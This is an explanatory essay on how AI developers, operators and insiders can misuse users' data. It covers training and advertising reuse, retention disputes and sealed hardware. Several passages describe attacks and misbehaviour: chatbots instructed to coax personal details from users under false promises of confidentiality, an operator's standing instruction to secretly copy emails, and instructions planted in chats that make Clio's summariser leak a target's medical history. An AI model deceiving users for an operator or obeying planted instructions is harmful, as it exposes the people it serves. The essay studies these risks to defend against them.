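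Agents also save conclusions about their users. From Keane's messages, the agent might have recorded that he is depressed, is getting divorced and is free only on Tuesday afternoons. Someone who reads that entry doesn't have to read the emails, much as the names customers gave their cameras saved the Ring employee from searching. The conclusions may also be wrong, and Keane can't correct them if he doesn't know they exist.

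An agent also makes searching easier. A curious receptionist who once had to open records one by one can now ask which patients on a certain street take antidepressants. If the harness uses its own broad credential instead of the receptionist's, it becomes a confused deputy, and its answer may draw on records that the receptionist's login can't open.

In the OpenAI case, the engineer allegedly used an internal AI tool to look for information about executives' trips to Saudi Arabia, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* (2026), which summarizes Reuters' reporting. Sources told Reuters that staff could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their work, and that this had become more worrying because agents could search large volumes of material quickly. OpenAI responded that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate, restricted systems.

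An insider can use the agent's standing credentials to act as well as read. The manager could add one line to Brook Street's standing instructions, telling the agent to copy every email about a legal claim to another mailbox. This would resemble prompt injection, except that the instruction would come from an authorised administrator through the proper channel, so a model trained to obey the operator would probably comply. The copying would continue overnight and during the manager's holidays, perhaps under Adler's name.

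## How developers and operators reuse user data

An AI company can fire an engineer for reading Ruth Adler's drafts out of curiosity and still decide to train its next model on them. Brook Street's partners could likewise decide to search patients' messages to find new business.

A company reuses data when it uses the data for a purpose other than the one the person supplied it for. Much reuse is harmless. For example, few patients would mind if a medical practice counted last winter's flu calls to decide how many receptionists it needs. Under the principle of purpose limitation, companies may not use data for a purpose incompatible with the one they collected it for, so most disputes are about which purposes are compatible.

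### The argument from consent

Critics of reuse argue that a company misuses people's data when it takes information they gave an agent for a task and later uses it for its own benefit, even if every employee follows the rules. In the critics' view, people haven't agreed to the new use if they don't know about it or can't easily refuse it.

Companies defend this reuse by pointing out that they publish what they do and that many of them let users switch training off. They also argue that the data makes models better and safer for everyone, and that a free service has to make money somehow.

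The argument depends largely on how much users know and how hard it is to refuse, because someone who understands a new use of their data and could easily refuse it has in effect agreed to it. The replies that don't concern notice or refusal don't answer the objection directly. Medical research helps patients, for example, but hospitals still ask people before enrolling them in a trial.

### What six companies' policies allow

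*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines what six US companies told users of their consumer chatbots as of May 2025. By some estimates, the six have nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The researchers started from each company's main privacy policy and followed its links, then opened new accounts to collect what a new user would see. They coded the resulting 28 documents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law, and a second researcher checked each person's coding.

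| Company | Trains on consumer chats by default | Clear way to refuse | How long it keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Apparently | Not stated | No fixed limit |
| Anthropic | Yes, after a change in autumn 2025 | Yes | 30 days, or five years if the user allows training |
| Google | Yes | Unclear | 18 months unless the user changes it, and three years for chats that staff review |
| Meta | Yes | Not stated | No fixed limit |
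| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Deletes periodically |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No fixed limit |

Amazon's privacy policy doesn't mention AI training, so its entry is based on a notice inside its chatbot. Google's entry is unclear because the paper's table lists an opt-out, but its text reports no clear way to opt out. All six companies appear to keep some chats indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks.

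Chats are unusually revealing. A form might record that someone has HIV, but a person asking a chatbot for advice may also explain how they caught it. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training on them. King and colleagues note that this helps but doesn't solve the problem, because what a person describes can still identify them, and models can infer details they left out.

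Some of the companies also combine chats with other data. Microsoft's training data includes activity on its search engine and people's interactions with its advertisements. Meta uses posts, photos and captions from its social networks, though not private messages. Four of the six appear to train on chats from children aged 13 to 18, although Google does so only if the child opts in.

The study covers documents, so it can establish only what companies have reserved the right to do. Meta or Google could be training on much less than their wording allows. King and colleagues assume that a company trains on chats unless it explicitly rules this out, which is a reasonable but unconfirmed guess. This uncertainty still weakens the companies' case on consent, because users can't meaningfully agree to a practice that five researchers couldn't determine from the documents.

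### Notice and refusal in practice

Few people read privacy policies, and the policies alone don't always explain how a company handles user data. Researchers needed six documents, including four pages of frequently asked questions, to find out how OpenAI handled chats. Policies also change. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists seven sets of changes between December 2024 and July 2026. Several were minor, but users could only tell by reading them.

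Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if the user had opted in. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) describes how the company then asked existing users to choose whether to allow training. They saw a pop-up with the new terms and a training setting, and after October 8 they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. They could change the setting later.

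Anthropic presents this as giving users a choice, while King and colleagues class it as training by default with an opt-out. The pop-up showed every active user the question, which a policy page doesn't do. It also interrupted people who wanted to get back to work, so some probably agreed without thinking. This consent was better than in most of the other cases, but it's hard to know how much better without asking users what they thought they had accepted.

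The choice also affected how long Anthropic keeps a conversation. For someone who has one conversation a day, 30-day retention leaves 30 conversations on the company's servers, while five-year retention eventually leaves about 1,826. A court order, a thief or a snooping employee could expose all of them. The new terms cover old conversations only if the user resumes them, so resuming a chat about a past illness puts it under the longer period.

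Users can delete a conversation to keep Anthropic from using it for future training, but deletion doesn't affect models already trained on it.

A pop-up also gets consent only from the user, even when the chat contains other people's information. Suppose Adler connects her personal Claude account to her own email and allows training. If Claude reads a message from her sister about a miscarriage, the sister's news becomes part of a conversation that Adler agreed to share. Anthropic publishes a separate privacy policy for people who don't use its products, but the sister would have no reason to look for it unless she knew that Claude had read her email. This is a bigger problem for agents than for chatbots, because an agent can read a whole mailbox and its user may not know which messages it opened.

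### Better models and free services

Anthropic told users that their data would improve Claude's coding and reasoning, and make its systems for detecting harmful content less likely to flag harmless conversations. Both improvements are plausible and would benefit users. It is much less clear that a company has to use people's chats without asking first to achieve them, since Anthropic itself spent years training only on chats from people who had opted in.

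The argument that users give up their data in exchange for a free service fails for many of the people it is meant to cover. Anthropic's 2025 change applied to both its free plan and its paid Pro and Max plans. It didn't apply to customers on business contracts, and King and colleagues found that companies typically exclude business customers' data from training unless the customer opts in.

A simple explanation for the difference is that businesses negotiate and can take a large contract elsewhere. One could also defend the difference by pointing out that businesses hold other people's data and have legal duties to protect it, but many consumer chats contain other people's data too, as Adler's would.

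### Retention terms for businesses

A 2026 dispute over data retention showed how much that bargaining power matters. Some organisations had contracts under which Anthropic kept none of their prompts or answers. In June, when it released Claude Fable 5, Anthropic ended this for its most capable models and began keeping the data for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their chats.

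The reason was safety. Some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work, and others spread an operation over many accounts. A system that examines each request and then discards it can't detect either pattern. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that the use of stolen business credentials is hard to identify without a record of normal use. It also states that Anthropic has "never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will."

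Anthropic's data retention policy is the strongest case for reuse in this dispute, because the company told customers in advance, kept the data briefly, limited who could read it, and used it to stop crimes that could hurt the same customers. The customers still objected, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic's prediction that the policy would "pose real risks to our business success". Meanwhile, OpenAI was designing a safety system that wouldn't retain eligible business customers' data, though it didn't cover ordinary ChatGPT users.

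Anthropic then worked out an alternative with more than 100 customers, including large banks. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that an early version was due to launch on November 23. The customer still has to keep prompts and answers for 30 days, but in its own cloud storage and under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the stored data from time to time. If it finds something suspicious, the customer gets the details, and Anthropic learns only that there was an alert.

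The terms for Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on November 9, follow the same pattern. Webtekno's *Anthropic, Yeni Claude Fable 5.2 ve Mythos 5.2 Modellerini Tanıttı* reports that customers who don't use the alternative accept 30-day retention. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, some eligible organisations can have zero retention for a limited time while the alternative is rolled out. An eligible bank can therefore prevent Anthropic from storing its conversations, but someone who asks the same model about a lump in their breast on a consumer plan can't. Brook Street, a practice with four doctors, is also a business customer, but it would have to find out whether it is eligible.

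### Advertising

Developers can use chats to target advertising at the people who wrote them, as well as to train models that millions of people use. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would start using people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might see advertisements for hiking boots. The change took effect that December. Users could opt out only by not using the AI, though Meta initially exempted the European Union, Britain and South Korea. Meta promised not to target advertisements using conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics.

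OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 with US adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It matched the advertisements to the topic of the conversation and, if the user left personalisation on, to past chats. OpenAI promised that advertisements wouldn't affect ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers wouldn't see anyone's chats, and that it wouldn't show advertisements next to sensitive topics such as health.

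These promises address the most obvious fear, that a company will hand over the chats, but they offer less protection against inference. Someone who asks for quiet hobbies, recipes without alcohol and a later start at work hasn't mentioned health, but together the requests may suggest a good deal about it. Advertisers can also learn things without seeing a chat. If a company pays to reach people who are discussing debt, it can guess that anyone who clicks on its advertisement was discussing debt.

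Anthropic told users in July 2026 that "Claude remains ad-free" and that it doesn't sell their data. The same update explains how Anthropic tailors recommendations when it promotes its own services, so Claude can be ad-free while Anthropic still makes commercial use of what it knows about its users.

### Operators who turn an agent on its users

Business terms protect Brook Street's data from the AI company, but they don't stop the practice from misusing the data of patients like Tom Keane. The practice writes the agent's standing instructions and holds its logs, so it could have the agent ask patients about their income while it books their appointments. Patients would have trouble noticing, since they can't see the instructions.

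Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested how well this would work. They recruited 600 people through an online research platform and kept 502 after removing careless responses. Each person chatted with one of 12 chatbots, assigned at random. The researchers made the chatbots by pairing each of three open models with each of four sets of instructions. Participants believed the study was about their experience of using a chatbot, and the researchers told them its real purpose afterwards.

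| Instructions | What the chatbot did | Personal information collected | Users' reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Chatted normally | Almost none | Low sense of risk |
| Direct | Asked for personal details at every turn | Most | High sense of risk, lower trust |
| Benefit first | Answered the user, then asked | About the same as direct | High sense of risk, lower trust |
| Reciprocal | Answered, sympathised, told stories about other people, promised confidentiality, then asked | Less than direct, far more than ordinary | Trusted about as much as the ordinary chatbot |

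The ordinary chatbot rarely asked questions, so the comparison with it mainly shows that people answer when asked. Of the other three approaches, Zhan and colleagues expected the benefit-first one to collect the most data, but it did no better than direct questions. One reason may be that 54% of the direct chatbots answered users' requests without being instructed to.

According to the abstract, the reciprocal approach was the most effective. That is true only if effectiveness includes avoiding suspicion as well as collecting data, because the direct and benefit-first approaches collected more. But users of those chatbots often lied to protect themselves. The researchers checked a sample of people who admitted giving false details, and confirmed this for 40 of them by comparing the chats with the recruitment platform's records. Of those 40, 33 had talked to a direct or benefit-first chatbot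 and four to a reciprocal one. An operator who wanted accurate information might therefore prefer the reciprocal chatbot.

The researchers also used a form before the chat to ask people for personal details in return for a more personalised experience. On the form, 24% gave any, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to one of the three prying chatbots. People who answered a chatbot also went into more detail.

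The participants were taking a paid survey and may have been more open than they would be with an unknown company. Some probably also thought they were there to answer questions. That would raise the amount of information people gave to all three prying chatbots, but it doesn't easily explain why they trusted one of them as much as the ordinary chatbot. All three models are more than two years old, and the larger of the two Llama models seemed to draw out more information than the small ones, so newer models may well be better at this.

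The reciprocal chatbot is a clear case of misuse because it promised confidentiality while collecting details for its operator. Honest agents also ask personal questions. Brook Street's agent might need to ask which medicines Keane takes before it books a blood test, and patients are likely to answer more fully if the agent is polite. The difference is whether each question serves the user's task.

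### Data collection by add-ons

Operators can expose users' data even if they don't design their agents to collect it, because the outside services they connect to those agents may collect data. Two 2024 studies examined custom GPTs and similar apps, many of which use "actions", connections that let the model call outside services.

*On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (2024) examined 5,498 apps that used actions and classified 29.27% of the actions as collecting too much sensitive data. Most of these actions belonged to little-known services. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) found that advertising and marketing was the second most common function of third-party actions. One advertising service, AdIntelli, appeared in 3.5% of the GPTs that had actions. In two cases, an action could load other third-party actions while it ran, so even the GPT's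 developer might not know every company that could receive data.

These figures count apps and actions, not people, and one popular app could affect more users than a thousand obscure ones. They are also more than two years old. Websites have long let advertising services bring in other companies' trackers in a similar way, but GPTs can also pass on what users type. For example, a GPT that offers advice on divorce may send a service a summary of the marriage, where a website would have sent only which page the visitor had opened.

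Anthropic's July 2026 privacy update added details about what a third party receives when a user connects a service to Claude. This helps users who connect services themselves, but patients at Brook Street would depend on the practice for this information because it chooses the connections.

### What developers forbid

Developers limit how operators can use their models. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude lets operators restrict what Claude does and change its tone, but not make it work against the users it is talking to. Claude should refuse to help with illegal action against users, including unauthorised data collection, even if an operator tells it to.

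A model can follow a rule against collecting users' personal information only if it recognises when a request breaks that rule. All the models that Zhan and colleagues tested refused when told plainly to ask users for personal information, but complied when given a role in which the questions seemed natural. An operator that runs an open model on its own computers also doesn't have to accept any developer's terms.

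Developers can look for abuse in the data they retain, which complicates the dispute over retention. If Anthropic keeps a clinic's conversations for 30 days, it might notice that the clinic's agent was pressing patients for their bank details. If the clinic keeps the conversations itself, Anthropic's software sends the details of any alert to the clinic, which works well when a stranger has stolen the clinic's key but badly when the clinic is the culprit. Anthropic lists cyberattacks, biological weapons and leaked credentials as examples of misuse for this system, so it may not be looking for prying operators anyway. Keeping conversations private from the developer can therefore make it harder to protect users from the operator, and so far only developers and operators have taken part in the negotiations.

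### Two uses for one message

Suppose Keane writes to the practice to ask for an afternoon appointment because his new tablets make him drowsy in the mornings. The practice could later use the message to improve its scheduling agent or to sell supplements.

In the simplest version of the first case, someone at the front desk reads a month of messages to find out where the agent offered the wrong times, then rewrites its instructions. Nothing important changes in terms of contextual integrity, because the information stays with the practice on the terms under which Keane sent it. Receptionists have always learned from their mistakes in much the same way.

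If the company that sells the scheduling add-on uses the messages to train a product for other clinics, they reach a new recipient on different terms, because Keane wrote to get an appointment and the seller wants a better product. Removing his name would give him limited protection, since a message about drowsiness, a divorce and Tuesdays at the psychiatric clinic could identify him to anyone who knows him. The seller probably doesn't need the messages. It could record that a patient asked for an afternoon, was offered a morning and turned it down, which is most of what a scheduling agent has to learn. If the seller insists on the full text, the practice should ask what else it plans to do with it.

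In the second case, the agent searches for patients who mention tiredness and sends them an offer for an energy supplement that the practice sells. As in the earlier example of the office manager selling vitamins to depressed patients, no outsider receives the information, and the objection is to how the practice uses it. Keane shared it for his treatment, not to help the practice find customers. The objection is the same even though the partners made the decision instead of the office manager.

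Selling a supplement is sometimes treatment, though. If a blood test shows that Keane is short of vitamin D, Adler may properly recommend tablets, even ones the practice sells. One test is whether she would recommend the same tablets if he bought them somewhere else. The agent's offer fails this test because it came from a search for likely buyers, not from a doctor's finding.

A line in the practice's privacy notice wouldn't make the offer acceptable. Keane needs a doctor, and changing practices over one line would be a lot of trouble for someone who is already ill. He might also take a message from the practice's agent as medical advice. If the partners still wanted to make the offer, they could ask each patient separately and book the appointment whether or not the patient agreed.

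## Safeguards against insiders

Tom Keane can't see who reads Brook Street's logs or what the AI company does with its copy of his email, so every safeguard against insiders requires him to trust someone. If the safeguard is a promise, he has to trust the company to keep it and a regulator to notice if it doesn't. If the company controls its staff with approvals and logs, he has to trust its managers. Some companies now process data on sealed hardware that they can't read themselves, but he still has to trust the chipmakers, the auditors and the people who guard the data centre.

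### Promises and the laws behind them

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes purpose limitation a legal duty. Under Article 5, an organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes. If it wants to use the data for a new purpose without the person's consent or a law that provides for it, Article 6 requires it to assess whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. The factors it must consider include how closely the two purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the person, and safeguards such as encryption.

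If Brook Street were in the EU, it could probably read Keane's message about drowsy mornings to correct its booking agent, because that purpose is close to the original one and the new use could hardly hurt him. Nearly every factor would weigh against searching for tired patients to sell them supplements.

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The FTC relies mainly on a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. In 2021 the FTC accused the photo app Everalbum of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. The settlement required the company to delete the photos and the algorithms it had trained on users' photos. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over claims that it had kept children's voice recordings and undermined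 parents' requests to delete them.

To prove deception, the FTC must show a misleading statement or omission, so it has a weaker case against a company that openly reserves the right to do almost anything with user data. The FTC can instead call a practice unfair, but then it must show substantial harm that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid.

European regulators have stronger rules, but enforcing them can take years. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because it saw no legal basis for collecting personal data to train ChatGPT. OpenAI restored the service about a month later with clearer notices and a way to object to training. In December 2024 the authority fined the company €15 million. OpenAI appealed, and in March 2026 a court in Rome reportedly annulled the fine, a ruling that can be appealed only to Italy's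 highest court.

A court can also override a promise to delete. The 2025 order that made OpenAI preserve its logs came from a copyright suit by The New York Times and other publishers, who argued that deleted chats might contain evidence of copied articles. OpenAI told customers that the order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, or businesses whose contracts barred it from storing any of their data. OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended in September 2025. The court later ordered it to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld that ruling in January 2026.

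OpenAI keeps even "temporary" chats for up to 30 days (Christakis and Swire, 2026, *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*), and a court can demand them while they exist. Promising to delete data therefore protects users much less than never storing it.

### Approvals, logs and short retention

A company with good internal controls denies its staff access to user data by default. An engineer who needs a transcript must give a reason and get a second person's approval, which covers only that transcript and expires after a few hours. The system records each step. An employee could then snoop undetected only if a colleague accepted a false reason and nobody questioned the record.

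Brook Street could do something similar, but its office manager runs the system that would keep the log. The practice should send the log of records the manager opens to one of the doctors and store it where the manager can't edit it. The log also shouldn't copy the patients' data. It can show that someone opened Keane's record at 9:14 for a referral without repeating what the record contains.

These controls work only while they are switched on. Anthropic gave about 50,000 vendor contractors a version of Claude with some of its blocking turned off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The same setting also turned off the logging, so no reviewer saw the traffic that the filters would have flagged. The chats were the contractors' own, not users', but a company could also mistakenly turn off its log of who reads users' chats,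 and users would have no way of noticing.

Deleting data sooner leaves less for a snooper, a thief or a court to obtain, but it also destroys evidence. If a company deletes everything after 30 days and then learns of an attack like ShadowLeak, it can't search older logs to find out whether anyone used the attack.

### Hardware that the company can't read

Companies routinely encrypt data in storage and in transit, but in practice a model has to work on readable text. It is possible to compute directly on encrypted data, but Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, estimate that this takes 100 to 10,000 times the normal computation, which is impractical for large models.

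Confidential computing is a less computationally demanding approach that uses a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware seals off from the rest. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the processor encrypts that part's memory with keys that the server's operating system never holds. An administrator with full control of the server would see only encrypted data there.

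Apple brought this idea to consumer AI in 2024 with Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires that user data be available to nobody but the user, "not even to Apple staff, not even during active processing". Apple also left out the tools that engineers normally use to log in to a server and inspect a fault, according to a passage that Gruber (2024) quotes. Apple engineers therefore can't open a user's request, even to fix a bug.

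WhatsApp's version, Private Processing, has published its design in the most detail. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which the company updated in October 2026, describes what happens when a user asks for a summary of unread messages:

1. The phone contacts Meta through a relay that another company runs. The relay can see who is asking but not the request, and Meta can see that a request has arrived but not whose it is.
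2. The sealed machine sends the phone an attestation, which is proof of the software it is running. The processor computes a fingerprint of that software as the machine starts and signs it with a key built into the chip. The signed report includes a random number that the phone has just supplied, so nobody can reuse an old report.
3. The phone checks the signature against the chipmaker's root key and the fingerprint against a public log that the internet company Cloudflare maintains. If either check fails, the phone sends nothing.
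4. The phone encrypts the messages with a key that only it and that sealed machine hold.
5. The machine decrypts the messages, runs the model, and encrypts the answer. It has no storage to write to and keeps nothing when the session ends.

Because the machine keeps no data between questions, the phone has to resend the earlier conversation with each new one. In May 2026 Meta extended the system from summaries and writing help to whole conversations with its AI, under the name Incognito Chat.

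Google's *Private AI Compute* describes a similar system, announced in November 2025, that supports suggestions and recording summaries on Pixel phones. It protects ordinary processing with AMD's technology and runs the models on Google's own chips, whose protection Google describes as comparable. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple began running some of its requests on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres in 2026, including requests in which a model uses tools. Google would own the building and the servers, but Apple's devices would accept only software that Apple had approved, so someone at either company would find it harder to cheat alone.

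### How the seal can fail

Attestation proves which software is running, but someone still has to check that the software is safe. Before the WhatsApp launch, the security company Trail of Bits found 28 problems, eight of them severe. Its account, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), describes one that a malicious Meta employee could have exploited. The machine loaded some settings after the processor had taken the software's fingerprint. The employee could have used those settings to load extra code that copied out every message, and the attestation would still have looked correct.

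The original attestation also lacked the random number, so an attacker who broke into one sealed machine once could have reused that machine's report indefinitely on a fake server. Meta fixed both problems. Of the 28 problems, it fixed 16 completely and four partly, and gave reasons for leaving eight minor ones.

The public log must also be in use. In May 2026 the security company Secorizon examined 40 sections of the log for Meta's system and found that 30 were still at their first entry and ten had never started, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat*. This casts doubt on how well outsiders could check the system, though it doesn't show that Meta could read anyone's chats. Researchers can inspect the system's programs but not the models or their standing instructions, which Meta keeps private.

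The Hacker News (2025) reported that reviewers from the security company NCC Group found a smaller weakness in Google's system, where the timing of traffic through the relay could identify users in some conditions. Google considered the risk low because so many people's requests pass through the relay at once.

Physical attacks are harder to fix. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, announced in October 2025, on sealed hardware from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The attacker needs physical access to the server, control of its operating system, and a device that monitors traffic between the processor and its memory. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from secondhand parts for less than $1,000.

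Researchers extracted a key from Intel machines that let them forge attestations, so an unsealed computer could pass as a sealed one. They also passed Nvidia's check while running work on its chips without any protection. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that it doesn't design these products to withstand such attacks. Intel has indicated that it can't fix its current processors with an update.

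A stranger who emails Brook Street won't get near the server, so the attack adds little to what an outsider can do. But a technician in the data centre may have the access it requires, and sealed hardware is supposed to protect users from the company that employs that technician. Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting only particular chips in places known to be secure. Meta publishes a list of its authorised machines, and Apple keeps a permanent record of the Google hardware it uses. Either precaution would help against a forged report from an unlisted machine, but not necessarily against a technician who tampered with a listed one.

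The relay would prevent the technician from choosing whose requests reached that machine. Apple goes further and requires proof from at least two independent suppliers for components that could leak data, so a key extracted from one supplier's chip wouldn't be enough. These precautions would make it difficult to spy on a particular person, though someone who didn't care whose messages they got would face fewer obstacles.

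### What sealing leaves open

Suppose Brook Street's agent ran entirely inside a sealed environment, and a stranger's email caused it to send out Keane's record. The processor would hide the data from the AI company's staff and the attestation would be correct, but the agent would still email the record to the stranger. Forough and colleagues place the agent's tools and external services outside the sealed environment. Sealing protects the agent's work from the people who run the computer, but it does not stop a hijacked agent from misusing the permissions it holds inside that environment.

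Meta argues that an injection can't expose data in Private Processing because the features share nothing with anyone else. That is convincing for summaries but less so for web searches, because the model's search queries leave the sealed environment as readable text and pass through Meta's ordinary servers to a search company. Meta allows five queries of up to 100 characters for each request, partly to limit injection, but 500 characters could still hold a name and a diagnosis. An attacker would need some way to see the queries. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity to them, but their text might identify the user. People can turn searches off.

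Sealing the model also does not protect against misuse by the operator. Brook Street's office manager could still open the agent's mailbox, read its logs on the practice's own system and change its standing instructions. If the operator told the agent to ask patients about their income, the sealed hardware would run that instruction unchanged.

### Studying conversations without reading them

Developers have legitimate reasons to want to know what people do with their models. Anthropic built a tool called Clio, now Anthropic Insights, to find out without having staff read the chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe four layers of protection:

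1. A model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries and drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details.
4. A model reads the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals something private.

Analysts see only the descriptions, such as "help with debugging code." Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool on 19,476 invented chats, and it put them in the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final descriptions. But each description covers many conversations, so the audit checked far fewer than 5,000 descriptions, and it didn't include anyone trying to extract data.

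*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on Clio by someone who knows a person's age, sex and one symptom and wants to learn their illness. The attacker submits chats that resemble the target's, so that Clio groups them together, and plants instructions in them that make the summarising model reveal the target's details. On a local copy of Clio with invented medical chats, the attack recovered the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases and was almost never wrong when it produced an answer. Clio's final privacy check missed major leaks.

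The attack never touched Anthropic's live system, and fewer chats were vulnerable when the total number of chats was large. The dispute became more pressing in August 2026, when Anthropic published results from a pilot with three outside research institutions. Two teams each studied about 250,000 Claude conversations, and a third studied the same number from Claude Code. Anthropic says its staff checked every group by hand before sharing it, and that the auditors it hired couldn't identify any users.

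Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider someone who both plants conversations and sees the results, such as one of the researchers or a friend of theirs. They are right, though an attacker might need to plant millions of chats to get enough of them into a sample. An Anthropic employee who could see the tool's results would be in much the same position. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the result, is a more dependable safeguard. Tamkin and colleagues considered it hard to apply to written descriptions, but Annamalai and colleagues point to another system, URANIA, that offers formal guarantees.

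Anthropic also uses Clio to look for abuse, with fewer privacy protections. Safety staff see small groups as well as large ones, the final privacy check doesn't run, and they can trace results to individual accounts. This let them find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. Only a few authorised people can see these results, so this use again relies on ordinary access control.

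### Screening what nobody can read

If a developer seals a conversation, neither its ordinary software nor its staff can check it for planted instructions or signs of abuse.

Sealing conversations can also make it harder to hold a developer responsible. Christakis and Swire observe that lawsuits against chatbot companies often depend on what the company knew, so a company that can't read its chats is less exposed to liability. A company might therefore seal conversations partly to protect itself. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, also worried about a lack of accountability for the AI's answers, according to eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private*.

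Meta runs the detectors inside the sealed environment. The model can refuse a request, and separate software with full access to the text can block one. The user gets an encrypted refusal, and Meta's staff learn nothing. Meta also hides the amount of traffic between the main program and the detectors, because someone could otherwise guess which requests the detectors had flagged. Users who want a person to look at a conversation can report it, which sends Meta only that conversation.

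This works well for planted instructions. To judge whether an email is an attempt to hijack Adler's agent, a detector needs the email, Adler's request and the action the agent is about to take, which are all already inside. The detector can block the action there and warn Adler, who has good reason to report the email. The developer would still lose the ability to search old conversations for attacks the detector missed.

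This approach works less well for detecting abuse by users, because abusive users won't report themselves. A sealed detector can block a single dangerous request, but it can't easily compare accounts, which is how Clio found the spam network.

A developer could let the sealed detector send out a short alert, such as an account number and the category of abuse. But if the developer could secretly replace a detector for bomb-making with one for pregnancy or union membership, it could search everyone's private chats without reading them. Recording every version in a public log would reveal that the detector had changed, but not what it now looked for. Publishing that as well would help attackers practise against it. Independent auditors could test each version in private, with a public limit on the number of alerts, but users would then have to trust the auditors.

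Under Anthropic's arrangement with large businesses, the customer stores the conversations and receives the alerts, which avoids that difficulty for a bank with its own security team. The arrangement would be little use to someone on a free plan, who has no such team and might be the person under suspicion.

| Safeguard | Snooping employee | Company reuse | Malicious operator | Court order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
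| Promises and law | Allows punishment if someone finds out | Limits it where the law or the promise is specific | Also bind the operator, but patients may never notice a breach | Gives way to the order |
| Approvals and logs | Deter snooping and help to catch it | Little effect, since managers can approve the reuse | Little effect if the operator runs them | No protection, and the logs may be evidence |
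| Short retention | Leaves less to read | Leaves less to reuse, unless training happens first | Works only if the operator deletes its copies too | Leaves less to hand over, unless the court orders preservation |
| Sealed hardware | Keeps the AI company's staff out, barring a flaw or a physical attack | Prevents it if the attested software lets nothing out | No protection | Leaves the AI company little to produce, but not the user or operator |
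| Clio's group summaries | Remove one reason to open chats | Allow reuse in summary form | Safety searches might reveal a pattern | No protection for stored chats |
| Detectors inside the seal | Reduce the need for human reviewers | Remove one reason to keep chats | May block some harmful instructions | Need not leave a record |
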